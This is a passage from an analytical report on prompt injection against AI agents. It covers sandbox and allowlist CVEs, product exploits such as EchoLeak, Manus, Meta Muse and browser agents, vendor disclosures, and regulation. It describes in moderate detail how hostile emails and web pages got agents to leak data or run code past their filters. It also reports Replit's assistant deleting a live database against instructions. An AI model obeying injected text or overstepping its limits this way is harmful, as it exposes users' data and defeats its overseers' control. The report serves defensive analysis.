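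Users pay more attention to some prompts than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because plans more often need changes for ordinary reasons, but a plan also gives people something they can understand and correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo the action, and warn more strongly when they can't.

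By Anthropic's figures, an automated reviewer is better than a person who has stopped reading the prompts. But it is still a filter, and attackers can practise against it. In a two-week test by Apollo Research, a safety company, auto mode at first missed 12% of artificial attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may do this better when they expect one important decision than when they have already answered dozens of prompts.

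### When the code is wrong

Settings enforced in code can also fail, and public vulnerability records describe how. Each flaw gets a CVE number so that vendors and customers know they are discussing the same one.

CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports that attackers could bypass the list of forbidden commands in MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, and run their own commands (CVE-2026-2256). Code enforced this list, but a list of forbidden commands has the same weakness as a filter, because its author must anticipate every harmful variation. The centre, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommends a strict list of permitted commands instead, along with stronger isolation.

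Lists of permitted commands can have gaps too. According to *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, versions of the code editor Cursor before 2.3 could run some commands without approval even though they weren't on the list, and an attacker could use these to influence commands that were on it. A developer who listed only harmless commands could still have been exposed.

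The third case is the sandbox in Codex CLI, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes a bug in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 that let the model's output change which folder the sandbox allowed the agent to write to. This setting failed the test because the model could move the boundary that was supposed to contain it. The bug did not affect the sandbox's separate block on network access, which continued to work.

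The Codex flaw was in a specific piece of logic, so OpenAI could find it, replace it, and tell users which version contains the fix. Since version 0.39.0, the software has based the boundary on the folder where the user started the session, rather than on anything the model produces. If the new check is correct, rewording the attack won't bypass it.

No single faulty line of code makes the model obey a stranger's email. The vendor can retrain the model, but it can't guarantee that any version will treat every email as data rather than instructions. It can, however, show that an outside address never reaches the mail tool, because engineers can read the code that checks addresses and test it separately from the model.

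A flaw remains dangerous until it is repaired. When the CERT Coordination Center published its note in March 2026, it had received neither a patch nor a statement from MS-Agent's vendor. Other vendors can release a repair within days of learning about a flaw, but on a computer still running an old version of Codex CLI, the model's output can still move the boundary. Other flaws may remain undiscovered. Some of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed include formal analyses of their designs, but none proves that the working software enforces its policies correctly.

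## What has gone wrong in products already in use?

Researchers have repeatedly extracted private data from AI products on the market. Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations, which researchers usually report to the vendor before publishing. They show which protections failed outside the laboratory, but not how often criminals carry out similar attacks.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

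Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the employee's mail and files, so it reads messages from strangers alongside confidential documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three protections Copilot had in early 2025. A classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming text, a filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images to load only from approved addresses.

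In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group at the security firm Aim Security, found that a single email could get past all three. The attacker didn't need an account at the company. If the employee later asked Copilot a work question and Copilot drew on the email, confidential details from the employee's messages or files could reach the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have noticed, at most, what looked like a broken image.

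The classifier wrongly classified the email as normal business correspondence, and the link filter missed some forms of link. The browser rule worked as written, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that passed the data on. EchoLeak therefore relied on incomplete rules in code as much as on the classifier's error. But engineers can correct a rule once they know about the gap, as with the flaw in Codex's sandbox.

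Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025. Microsoft's record in the public database GCVE has a tag for services that only the vendor hosts, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing certain links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. These options limit what Copilot is allowed to read, whereas removing links and images is a change to a filter.

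Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports both scores and that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, since researchers carried out the exploit.

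Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak and may have had another since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 that also began with an email and exposed the user's inbox, although the user had to click a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. The official description closely resembles EchoLeak's, but it is too brief to establish that the cause was prompt injection.

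### The Manus email case

Manus is an agent that can run code on a server and connect to a user's Gmail account. Salt Labs, the research group of the security firm Salt Security, sent it an email containing a malicious instruction. Manus recognised the instruction, stopped, and notified the user, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. But the researchers noticed that Manus had started to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it.

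The researchers then sent another email, and this time the code in it ran on the agent's server. Manus warned the user afterwards. The code was a harmless test that showed a stranger could run code there, but the researchers did not demonstrate stealing anything.

The detector failed because its result came too late. A late warning still lets the user disconnect accounts and change passwords, but it can't undo what the code has done. A filter can prevent an action only if other software holds the action back until the filter has finished. Engineers can enforce this wait in code even if the filter's results are unreliable.

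Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and says the flaw can no longer be exploited. That leaves open whether the repair changed the model, the detector or the agent's permission to run code. An earlier flaw in Manus was more clearly about permissions. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* showed that hostile text could get the agent to give an outsider access to its development machine. The tool that opened the machine to the internet needed no one's approval.

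### Meta's Muse agent

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, shop and make payments, on 8 September 2026. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection but designed the surrounding system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Each user has a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. The agent runs in an isolated part of it and is not given real login credentials. A component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, handles all contact with the outside world. Separate classifiers inspect the model's inputs and outputs.

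A researcher nevertheless made a web page that caused Muse to perform actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta disclosed the finding on 2 November and paid $90,000 for it, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Meta reportedly repaired the filters and says they now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. eWEEK points out that Meta gave no false-alarm rate or independent confirmation. Testing 100 variations of a known attack is also only a static test.

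In September, Meta had responded to a different flaw by making the safety warning in Muse clearer. The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* reports that the user first had to select "allow" on a prompt containing a security notice, and that Meta later lowered its internal severity rating for the flaw. A clearer notice may stop some people from selecting "allow", but it doesn't change the model, the filters or the agent's permissions.

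Approval prompts did not protect against an attack on Meta Muse that the security firm NebuSec published in November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a hostile web page could extract a user's private conversations and stored memories without triggering a prompt. The attack could also be extended to the credentials that Muse stores for connected accounts, even though Meta had designed the system to keep these from the agent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, describes several flaws chained together.

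Several protections inside the virtual machine therefore failed together, but the attack stayed inside that one user's machine. NebuSec says the Muse team has fixed every weakness it describes.

### Agents in the browser

An agent in a user's browser can often act in every account the user is logged in to. In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents them as examples of one shared flaw. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which waited for the user to click before running any of nine built-in tasks. Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether the click was real, so any other installed extension could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

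Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. The flaw was a missing check in ordinary code, so the fix belongs in that code, and retraining the model would not help. This isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because nobody had to persuade the model of anything. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported a flaw with much the same effect earlier in 2026. Other July findings included attacks on ChatGPT's connections to outside services and on agents' memories, according to a list by the security firm Adversa AI. These attacks may be linked more by the access that people give to agents than by any single flaw.

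A demonstration by the security firm Zenity in August did rely on hostile text. The news site Notebookcheck reports that one email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox gave the attackers the contents of the user's Gmail and access to the entire Google Drive. They also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in a mode where Claude was supposed to ask before acting. This doesn't contradict the very low success rates in Anthropic's browser tests, because a demonstration needs only one message that works.

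Other vendors' browsers have similar problems. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, audited Perplexity's Comet and showed that an attacker could obtain private Gmail data. The security firm LayerX got six AI browsers, including Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Claude's extension, to reveal users' passwords. Most of them were still vulnerable when The Next Web published *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*.

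### Reports from firms that sell protection

Aim Security, Salt Security, Manifold, Zenity and LayerX sell security products or services. They have little reason to publish failed attacks, and they benefit when a flaw sounds severe. Their reports are therefore good evidence that a particular attack worked, especially if the maker of the attacked product confirms it, but poor evidence of how often attacks work.

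Salt Labs concluded from the Manus case that guardrails are necessary but not enough, and that companies must also secure what an agent does across its tools and interfaces. Salt Labs is part of Salt Security, which sells protection for such interfaces, so its advice deserves more caution than its technical finding. The commercial motive is not a strong reason to reject the conclusion, though, because the independent tests described earlier support it.

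A report by Rein Security about a retailer's shopping assistant has less support. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein claims that attackers could run code on the assistant's servers and that the retailer had not fixed this by July 2026, four months after learning of it. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check either claim with the company. One of the five stages was finding Google Maps access keys in the app's traffic, and exposing keys this way is a common kind of mistake in software without any AI. Rein concludes that companies need to monitor an agent's actions as well as the text entering and leaving the model. This may well be true, but the unconfirmed case adds little support for it.

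Vendors have the opposite conflict of interest. Meta had commercial reasons to prefer a lower severity rating for the September flaw. The $90,000 payment is more convincing evidence that the flaw was real, because a company is unlikely to pay that much for a flaw it considers imaginary.

### Attacks by criminals

In the clearest case of actual harm in 2026, attackers used very little trickery: they asked Meta's AI support bot for access to other people's Instagram accounts, some of them high-profile, and the bot gave it to them. Willison (2026) says he saw multiple sources verify the story.

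Account recovery normally makes people prove that an account is theirs, but Meta had given its support bot the power to skip that process. The bot was also available to people who weren't logged in, at least in the United States and Canada, according to *People found a way to trick Meta's AI*. Willison thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, and he advises against letting a support bot hand over an account in one step. Following that advice would mean changing the bot's permissions. A better-trained model might have refused more of these requests, but the bot would still have had the power to grant them.

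There is much less evidence that criminals use prompt injection in the stricter sense. On 13 August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. People rarely build tools for attacks they don't expect to use, so vendors and buyers have reason to prepare. But this doesn't show that anyone has lost money or data, and Microsoft said it knew of no victims of EchoLeak, the best-documented case.

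### Why so few losses are known

This is probably partly because criminals have not attacked AI agents very often. They already have phishing and stolen passwords, and the Instagram attackers got what they wanted just by asking. Widely used personal agents are also new. Muse had an estimated 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, in September 2026.

But the incentive to attack agents is growing. TechRadar quotes a Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

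Poor detection could also hide successful attacks. EchoLeak left no obvious sign, and Copilot's answer did not show that an outside email had influenced it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, in which a hostile email could make ChatGPT's deep research feature send out data from the user's inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might never have seen it. A vendor is better placed to search for such attacks, so Microsoft's statement is more informative than its customers' silence. But Microsoft had to look for emails that its own classifier had mistaken for normal correspondence.

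Vendors also disclose only part of what they learn. Meta had paid for 64 valid reports about Muse by early November, but its disclosure described only five. The September flaw became public because The Information, a news outlet, obtained an internal Meta report. Google was more open about its coding tool Antigravity in 2025. It publicly listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" that it was working to fix (Willison, 2025). But it excluded them from bug bounty rewards, which gave researchers less reason to report new examples.

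These factors don't apply equally to every kind of loss, and no one can say exactly how much each contributes. People usually notice when money disappears or when they can't log in to an account, and the Instagram takeovers became public. If criminals were regularly using agents to empty bank accounts, there would probably be many more reports, so low attack rates plausibly explain the lack of them. People are less likely to notice that emails or files have been copied, because they still have the originals. The lack of reported data theft is therefore weak evidence that it rarely happens, and no evidence that the products could withstand a determined attacker.

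### What the repairs changed

Where the repair is public, vendors mostly changed a filter or limited what the product can read or display. Microsoft reportedly did both with Copilot. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a data leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Vendors also retrain their models, as OpenAI does for Atlas.

Meta's own documents show limited trust in the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model, like many others, is susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injection when it acts as an agent. Sheasha expects Muse to make mistakes, however strong the model is, and relies on the surrounding system to limit the damage.

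Restricting permissions can stop an attack even when the model is fooled. Adversa AI tested the same kind of attack on xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, the Grok scenario did not work on Gemini because Google had not given Gemini's code tool access to outside websites. The researchers could still make Gemini produce content its safety filters would normally block. xAI acknowledged Adversa's report in June but did not say when it would fix the problem.

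Vendors seem most willing to enforce a limit when it makes the product little less useful. Amazon Q remained useful without clickable links, but Muse would lose much of its purpose if it couldn't read web pages and act on what it found. When a malicious page got past Muse's safeguards, Meta kept that ability and trained its classifiers to recognise the attack.

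## What do vendors promise, and what do authorities ask of them?

In December 2025, two months after launching its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. In the same post, the company said its ultimate goal is for users to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

These statements are compatible, because people trust colleagues who could be fooled. But employers don't rely only on an accounts clerk's alertness; they also limit what the clerk can pay without a second signature. And a message that diverts one copy of an agent will often divert others, whereas a swindler has to fool each clerk separately.

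OpenAI describes Atlas's agent mode as one of its most general-purpose features, yet it tells users to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Many people want an agent for exactly this kind of request. OpenAI is therefore asking customers to give up some of the product's appeal to reduce their risk.

Some outside experts thought OpenAI was working on the wrong part of the problem. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who said the company would earn users' trust through automated attack testing, reinforcement learning and rapid response. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security replied that such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, and that these systems need much clearer boundaries on what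 they may do. Two months later OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, which set such boundaries but was off by default.

### What the four largest labs disclose

Vendors are usually more candid in their technical documents than in their launch announcements, but they differ greatly in what they measure. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published about injection tests by late May 2026. The table summarises its findings.

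| Company and product | What it tested | What it published | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Attack success rates, with and without safeguards | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connections to outside services, using known attacks | One robustness score, 0.963 | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No injection test in its model card or safety framework report | A claim of increased resistance, without a number | No |
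| Meta, Llama safeguards | Two safeguards on the AgentDojo benchmark | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% | No |

These results can't show which company's product is safest. OpenAI's score measures resistance, so a higher number is better, while Anthropic's rates measure successful attacks. Meta tested its safeguards on a public benchmark, not on a finished product.

OpenAI's score was also lower than the 0.998 of its previous model, GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI published both scores but didn't describe the change as a regression, as Anthropic did when its coding results got worse.

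Of the four vendors, Anthropic published the highest attack success rates that spring, including 31.5% for browser attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards. VentureBeat argues that this number should count in Anthropic's favour, since the others gave customers nothing comparable. It is right that vendors have an incentive to test less rigorously or disclose less. Without a common test, a company that pays skilled attackers to find weaknesses will look less secure than one that runs a list of old attacks or publishes nothing. But VentureBeat overstates the test when it says the browser attacker adapted in real time, because professionals had prepared those attacks against an earlier model.

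The comparison also leaves out research papers, which matter most for Google. Google DeepMind has published detailed studies of attacks on Gemini, including the one in which groups of agents attacked Gemini 4 Argon. These studies contain more useful evidence than many system cards, but customers have to find them and work out whether they apply to the version on sale.

OpenAI disclosed more in September, when its system card for GPT-6 Astra included attacks from Gray Swan's contests and the chance of success within 15 attempts. Meta acknowledged in its report on Muse Spark that the model is susceptible to injection. Still, each company chooses its own tests and can change them with the next release, so even one company's progress is hard to follow.

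### Who carries the remaining risk?

A sentence in a research post is usually not a contractual promise. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for users outside Europe, offered the service "as is" and made users bear the risk of using its outputs. They capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Under such terms, if the email assistant sent a user's tax records to a thief, the user could recover very little from the vendor by contract unless consumer law overrode the cap.

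Business customers can negotiate terms, but the standard terms may exclude the features most exposed to prompt injection. OpenAI, for example, puts its "Elevated Risk" labels, described earlier, on features that its standard warranties don't cover.

Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told VentureBeat that companies adopting AI take on a larger attack surface and have to protect the models themselves. CrowdStrike sells such protection, so it benefits if customers agree. But the terms above do leave most of the loss with the customer, which weakens the AI vendor's incentive to restrict a popular feature, although the vendor could still lose business after a publicised theft.

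### Advice from security agencies

Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk. He adds that no product can remove it entirely. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

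He also recommends that designers focus more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do than on keeping hostile text away from the model. This is the clearest official preference for enforced limits, but it appears in a blog post and is not legally binding.

Six agencies gave stricter advice in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The agencies give an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permission.

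Few companies could follow this advice and also use agents as vendors advertise them. An ordinary inbox contains contracts, medical appointments and complaints about colleagues, so even summarising unread mail involves sensitive information. The agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

Their detailed recommendations cover very different kinds of protection. They recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, adversarial training and injection filters, and say that controls on input can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also recommend constraints "that agents cannot override", and say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when human approval is needed. These last two recommendations would pass the test described earlier, which assumes that the model does whatever the attacker wants.

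One of the agencies' scenarios shows why software should check permissions before every action. A company lets a customer-support agent use account tools but checks the agent's permissions only when it starts. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component made by another firm. The agent still relies on the old check, so the attacker can use the agent to reach accounts and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check before each request could close this route, which a better prompt would not do.

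### What the standards cover

ETSI, a European standards body, published the technical specification *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in April 2025. It turns general advice into requirements that a company can work through. ETSI names indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. It divides the specification's 13 principles into 72 trackable ones, which cover a system's whole life, from its design to the disposal of its data.

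Several of the specification's principles are relevant to injection. Developers should design for security as well as performance, document their prompts, test the system appropriately and monitor its behaviour. The specification also limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs for its function. This can restrict what an injection can do, but an email assistant arguably needs permission to read every message and send mail to anyone, so a developer could follow the rule and still build a product with all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

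The specification's terms don't help a buyer tell the two kinds of protection apart. It defines guardrails as "predefined constraints or rules" that control and limit a system's outputs and behaviours. This definition covers both an instruction in the system prompt and a block enforced in code, so a supplier could truthfully report having guardrails while relying only on the instruction.

In December 2025 ETSI adopted the requirements as a European Standard, EN 304 223. Wired-Gov reports that the British government will align its AI security code of practice with it. The standard is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

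In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance on agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked in January 2026 how developers should secure agents, including how to constrain and monitor what they can access. It named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) warned that unchecked security risks could undermine consumer confidence. NIST plans to use the replies to develop voluntary guidelines.

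The next month NIST began an initiative on agent standards. Its priorities are industry-led standards, openly developed protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

In October, NIST published ten practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about how to reduce agents' risks, although the six-agency guidance had appeared five months earlier. The practices deal with incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. They recommend giving an agent the least access it needs and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. Under the practices, developers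 should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

However, the main definition of a "control incident" excludes prompt injection, because it covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. If a stranger's message makes the email assistant forward the user's files, the agencies treat that action as instructed. The same leak would count as a control incident if the agent had decided by itself to forward the files.

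In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls this definition a blind spot and objects that the monitoring practices leave out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The criticism of the definition is only partly fair, because an attack by an outsider can already count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which older guidance exists. The recommended limits would also work against an outside attacker, since a network address stays blocked whether the agent or the attacker chose it.

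OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of software risks, is more direct about prompt injection. Its GenAI Security Project published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers, in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the guide links prompt injection to six of OWASP's ten categories of agent risk and traces the cause to the architecture of language models. The guide cites recorded flaws and breaches for nearly every category, whereas the 2025 edition mostly described plausible threats.

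The report also argues that companies should not leave safety and security to separate teams. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could have used the same permissions. Removing the assistant's ability to delete live data would have dealt with both risks.

OWASP's contributors don't regard any design rule as sufficient. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel calls the lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two useful for limiting damage, but says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the three properties. He also wants live monitoring and automatic containment. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells AI security, but the earlier example of an agent that edits a public page supports his point independently of its products.

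In August, OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement as well as recorded incidents. A month later, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a voluntary Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

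### What the law requires

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to resist prompt injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act lists several attacks that developers must address where appropriate, including inputs designed to make a model err. A message that diverts an agent seems to fit that description, though the Act doesn't name prompt injection.

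The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its own name on it. A business that uses the system has other duties, such as following the provider's instructions and arranging human oversight. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a vendor's model normally becomes the provider of that tool, so it can't leave compliance to the vendor.

Article 15 covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The recruitment tool in David C's example, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, would normally qualify. A general email assistant usually would not, even though it may have access to far more private data.

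The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing safety laws cover. Until 2 December 2027, selling a recruitment tool that follows instructions in CVs doesn't break Article 15, although other laws, such as data protection law, may still apply.

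#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers some products that Article 15 doesn't. It applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and to the maker's remote processing if the product needs it to work. It probably covers a downloaded browser with a built-in agent, but largely excludes a chat service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers.

The Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must provide an "appropriate" level of security based on the risks. Depending on their risk assessment, they must also ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways an attacker could get in, and reduce the harm an incident can do. Limiting what an agent can reach would help meet the last two duties, but the Act doesn't prescribe a design.

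It is unclear how the rule on known vulnerabilities applies to a language model. If "vulnerability" means a particular working attack, the vendor can retrain the model or add a filter before release. If it also covers the model's general tendency to follow hostile text, no vendor can claim to have removed it. A vendor could reasonably argue that the harm a vulnerability can do also matters, which would give the vendor a legal reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow.

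The Act's reporting duties began in September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must give an early warning within 24 hours. Other laws set different deadlines for reporting incidents, which Help Net Security lists as four hours for major incidents under the EU's rules for financial firms, 72 hours under New York's law on frontier models and 15 days under California's. Such laws could gradually produce better evidence about real attacks, but they apply only after someone notices that something has gone wrong.

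#### Deceptive claims in the United States

No general federal law specifies how American vendors must secure an AI agent, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. In 2025 it did so against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

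The FTC had already applied the same rule to physical security. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, of overstating how well the scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects. Evolv agreed to a settlement that let some schools cancel their contracts.

Neither case concerned prompt injection, but the Workado case closely resembles that of an injection filter that performs well only on familiar examples. A vendor that advertises "blocks 99% of attacks" based on a static test could face the same kind of complaint if customers think the figure covers attackers who adapt. Claiming only that a product "helps reduce the risk of prompt injection" is much safer legally, even if the product is no better. The law on deception therefore encourages accurate wording but doesn't require vendors to build stronger products.

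The FTC can also treat poor data security as an unfair practice, and has long done so against companies whose failures exposed customers' data. It generally expects "reasonable" security, a standard as flexible as the EU's "appropriate" security.

No regulator in the EU or the United States is publicly known to have penalised a company specifically over a prompt injection. This is probably because the main EU duties have not yet begun, the best-known attacks were demonstrations, and a regulator would need evidence that somebody suffered harm or relied on a false claim. The absence of penalties shows little about whether vendors' current protections would satisfy these laws.

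None of these laws expressly requires limits enforced outside the model. But what counts as appropriate or reasonable can change as security practice develops. If agencies keep recommending limits that an agent can't override, a company that gave its agent a payment tool with only a written warning may find it harder to defend that choice after a theft.

### Should the law prescribe the design?

Supporters of a mandate can point to the history of SQL injection. David C recalls that it took about a decade of breaches and data leaks before better defaults made such attacks rare, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most applications. A legal requirement might bring better defaults to AI products sooner. Customers can't inspect an agent's design before buying it, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, such as those whose emails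 are in the user's inbox.

Vendors' voluntary measures also seem weakest where the risk is greatest, because vendors are slow to restrict a feature that sells the product. A rule that applied to every vendor would at least keep cautious companies from losing customers to careless ones.

The comparison with SQL injection has a weakness, though. A parameterised query takes the programmer almost no extra effort and works as well as the unsafe version, whereas CaMeL, as described earlier, stops an agent from completing many tasks it could otherwise do. Requiring CaMeL everywhere would make many harmless products much worse, including ones that handle nothing worth stealing.

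Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. The AI Act's list of attacks includes poisoned training data and misleading inputs but omits the term "prompt injection", although the attack got its name in 2022, two years before the Act became law. A law that prescribed the defences of 2024 might have required marked text or a particular kind of filter, and attackers later beat both. Vendors could also meet a rule requiring human approval by showing people so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

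Industry groups prefer flexible rules for such reasons. ExecutiveGov reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, urges governments to take a risk-based approach suited to each context and to encourage industry-led standards. Its members would have to pay for stricter rules, so their preference is unsurprising, but the argument about context is sound because an agent that drafts poems doesn't need the same controls as one that pays invoices.

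It is less clear that requirements would slow the use of agents. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* argues that many organisations delay or abandon agents because strong security standards are missing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its reply to NIST's request, likewise expects companies and the public to adopt agents more readily if developers deal with the deeper security problems. Both are advocacy groups, and the reasons organisations give may not predict what they would buy. Still, customers have good reason to wait if they can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one.

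Outcome-based rules have their own difficulty because somebody has to measure the outcome. A regulator can crash a car into a wall and record the damage. It could also require that fewer than 1% of injections succeed, but the measured rate would depend on who attacked, how often they tried and whether they knew the defence. The four labs' disclosures show how differently companies measure this when they are free to choose, and a vendor that had to meet a target would have a strong incentive to choose weak attackers.

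A rule could avoid this by stating what an attack must never achieve. For example, it might require that text from an outsider can't by itself cause a payment to a new recipient. Vendors could meet the rule with a fixed plan, a list of approved recipients or a confirmation enforced by code, but not just by showing a low attack success rate.

European payment law already contains a rule much like this. When a customer approves an online payment, the bank must normally tie the approval to a specific amount and recipient, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. The bank can choose the technology. The rule doesn't stop a customer from approving a fraudulent payment, and it has exceptions, such as for small amounts and for recipients the customer has already marked as trusted.

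For AI agents, such a rule would make the most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting records or releasing confidential files. It would be a small burden on an email assistant, but a much larger one on vendors whose main selling point is an agent that acts on strangers' messages without asking anyone. Those vendors would probably oppose it most strongly.

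## How can a buyer or auditor check an assurance?

The assurance "protected against prompt injection" is too vague to test. If an attack works, the vendor can reply that the assurance never covered that kind of attack. The buyer's first job is to get the vendor to restate it as a claim that a test could disprove.

### From a slogan to a claim

*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an adaptive way of testing agents, describes what such a test needs. A test usually pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text goes somewhere in the emails or other data that the agent reads. The test also needs a rule for deciding whether the attacker reached the goal, which for agents is usually a program that checks what the agent did. For the email assistant, the program could search the outgoing mail for a particular file. A tester who read only the assistant's reply would miss a file that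 the assistant sent without mentioning it.

A testable claim about the email assistant would fill in six details:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Text and attachments in email from outside the company |
| Actions | Sending a file to an outside address |
| Attacker | An outsider who knows the defences and can practise on his own account |
| Attempts | 200 in each of 40 scenarios |
| Settings | Filter on, standard system prompt, no web search |
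| Version | The exact model and product release, with the date of the test |

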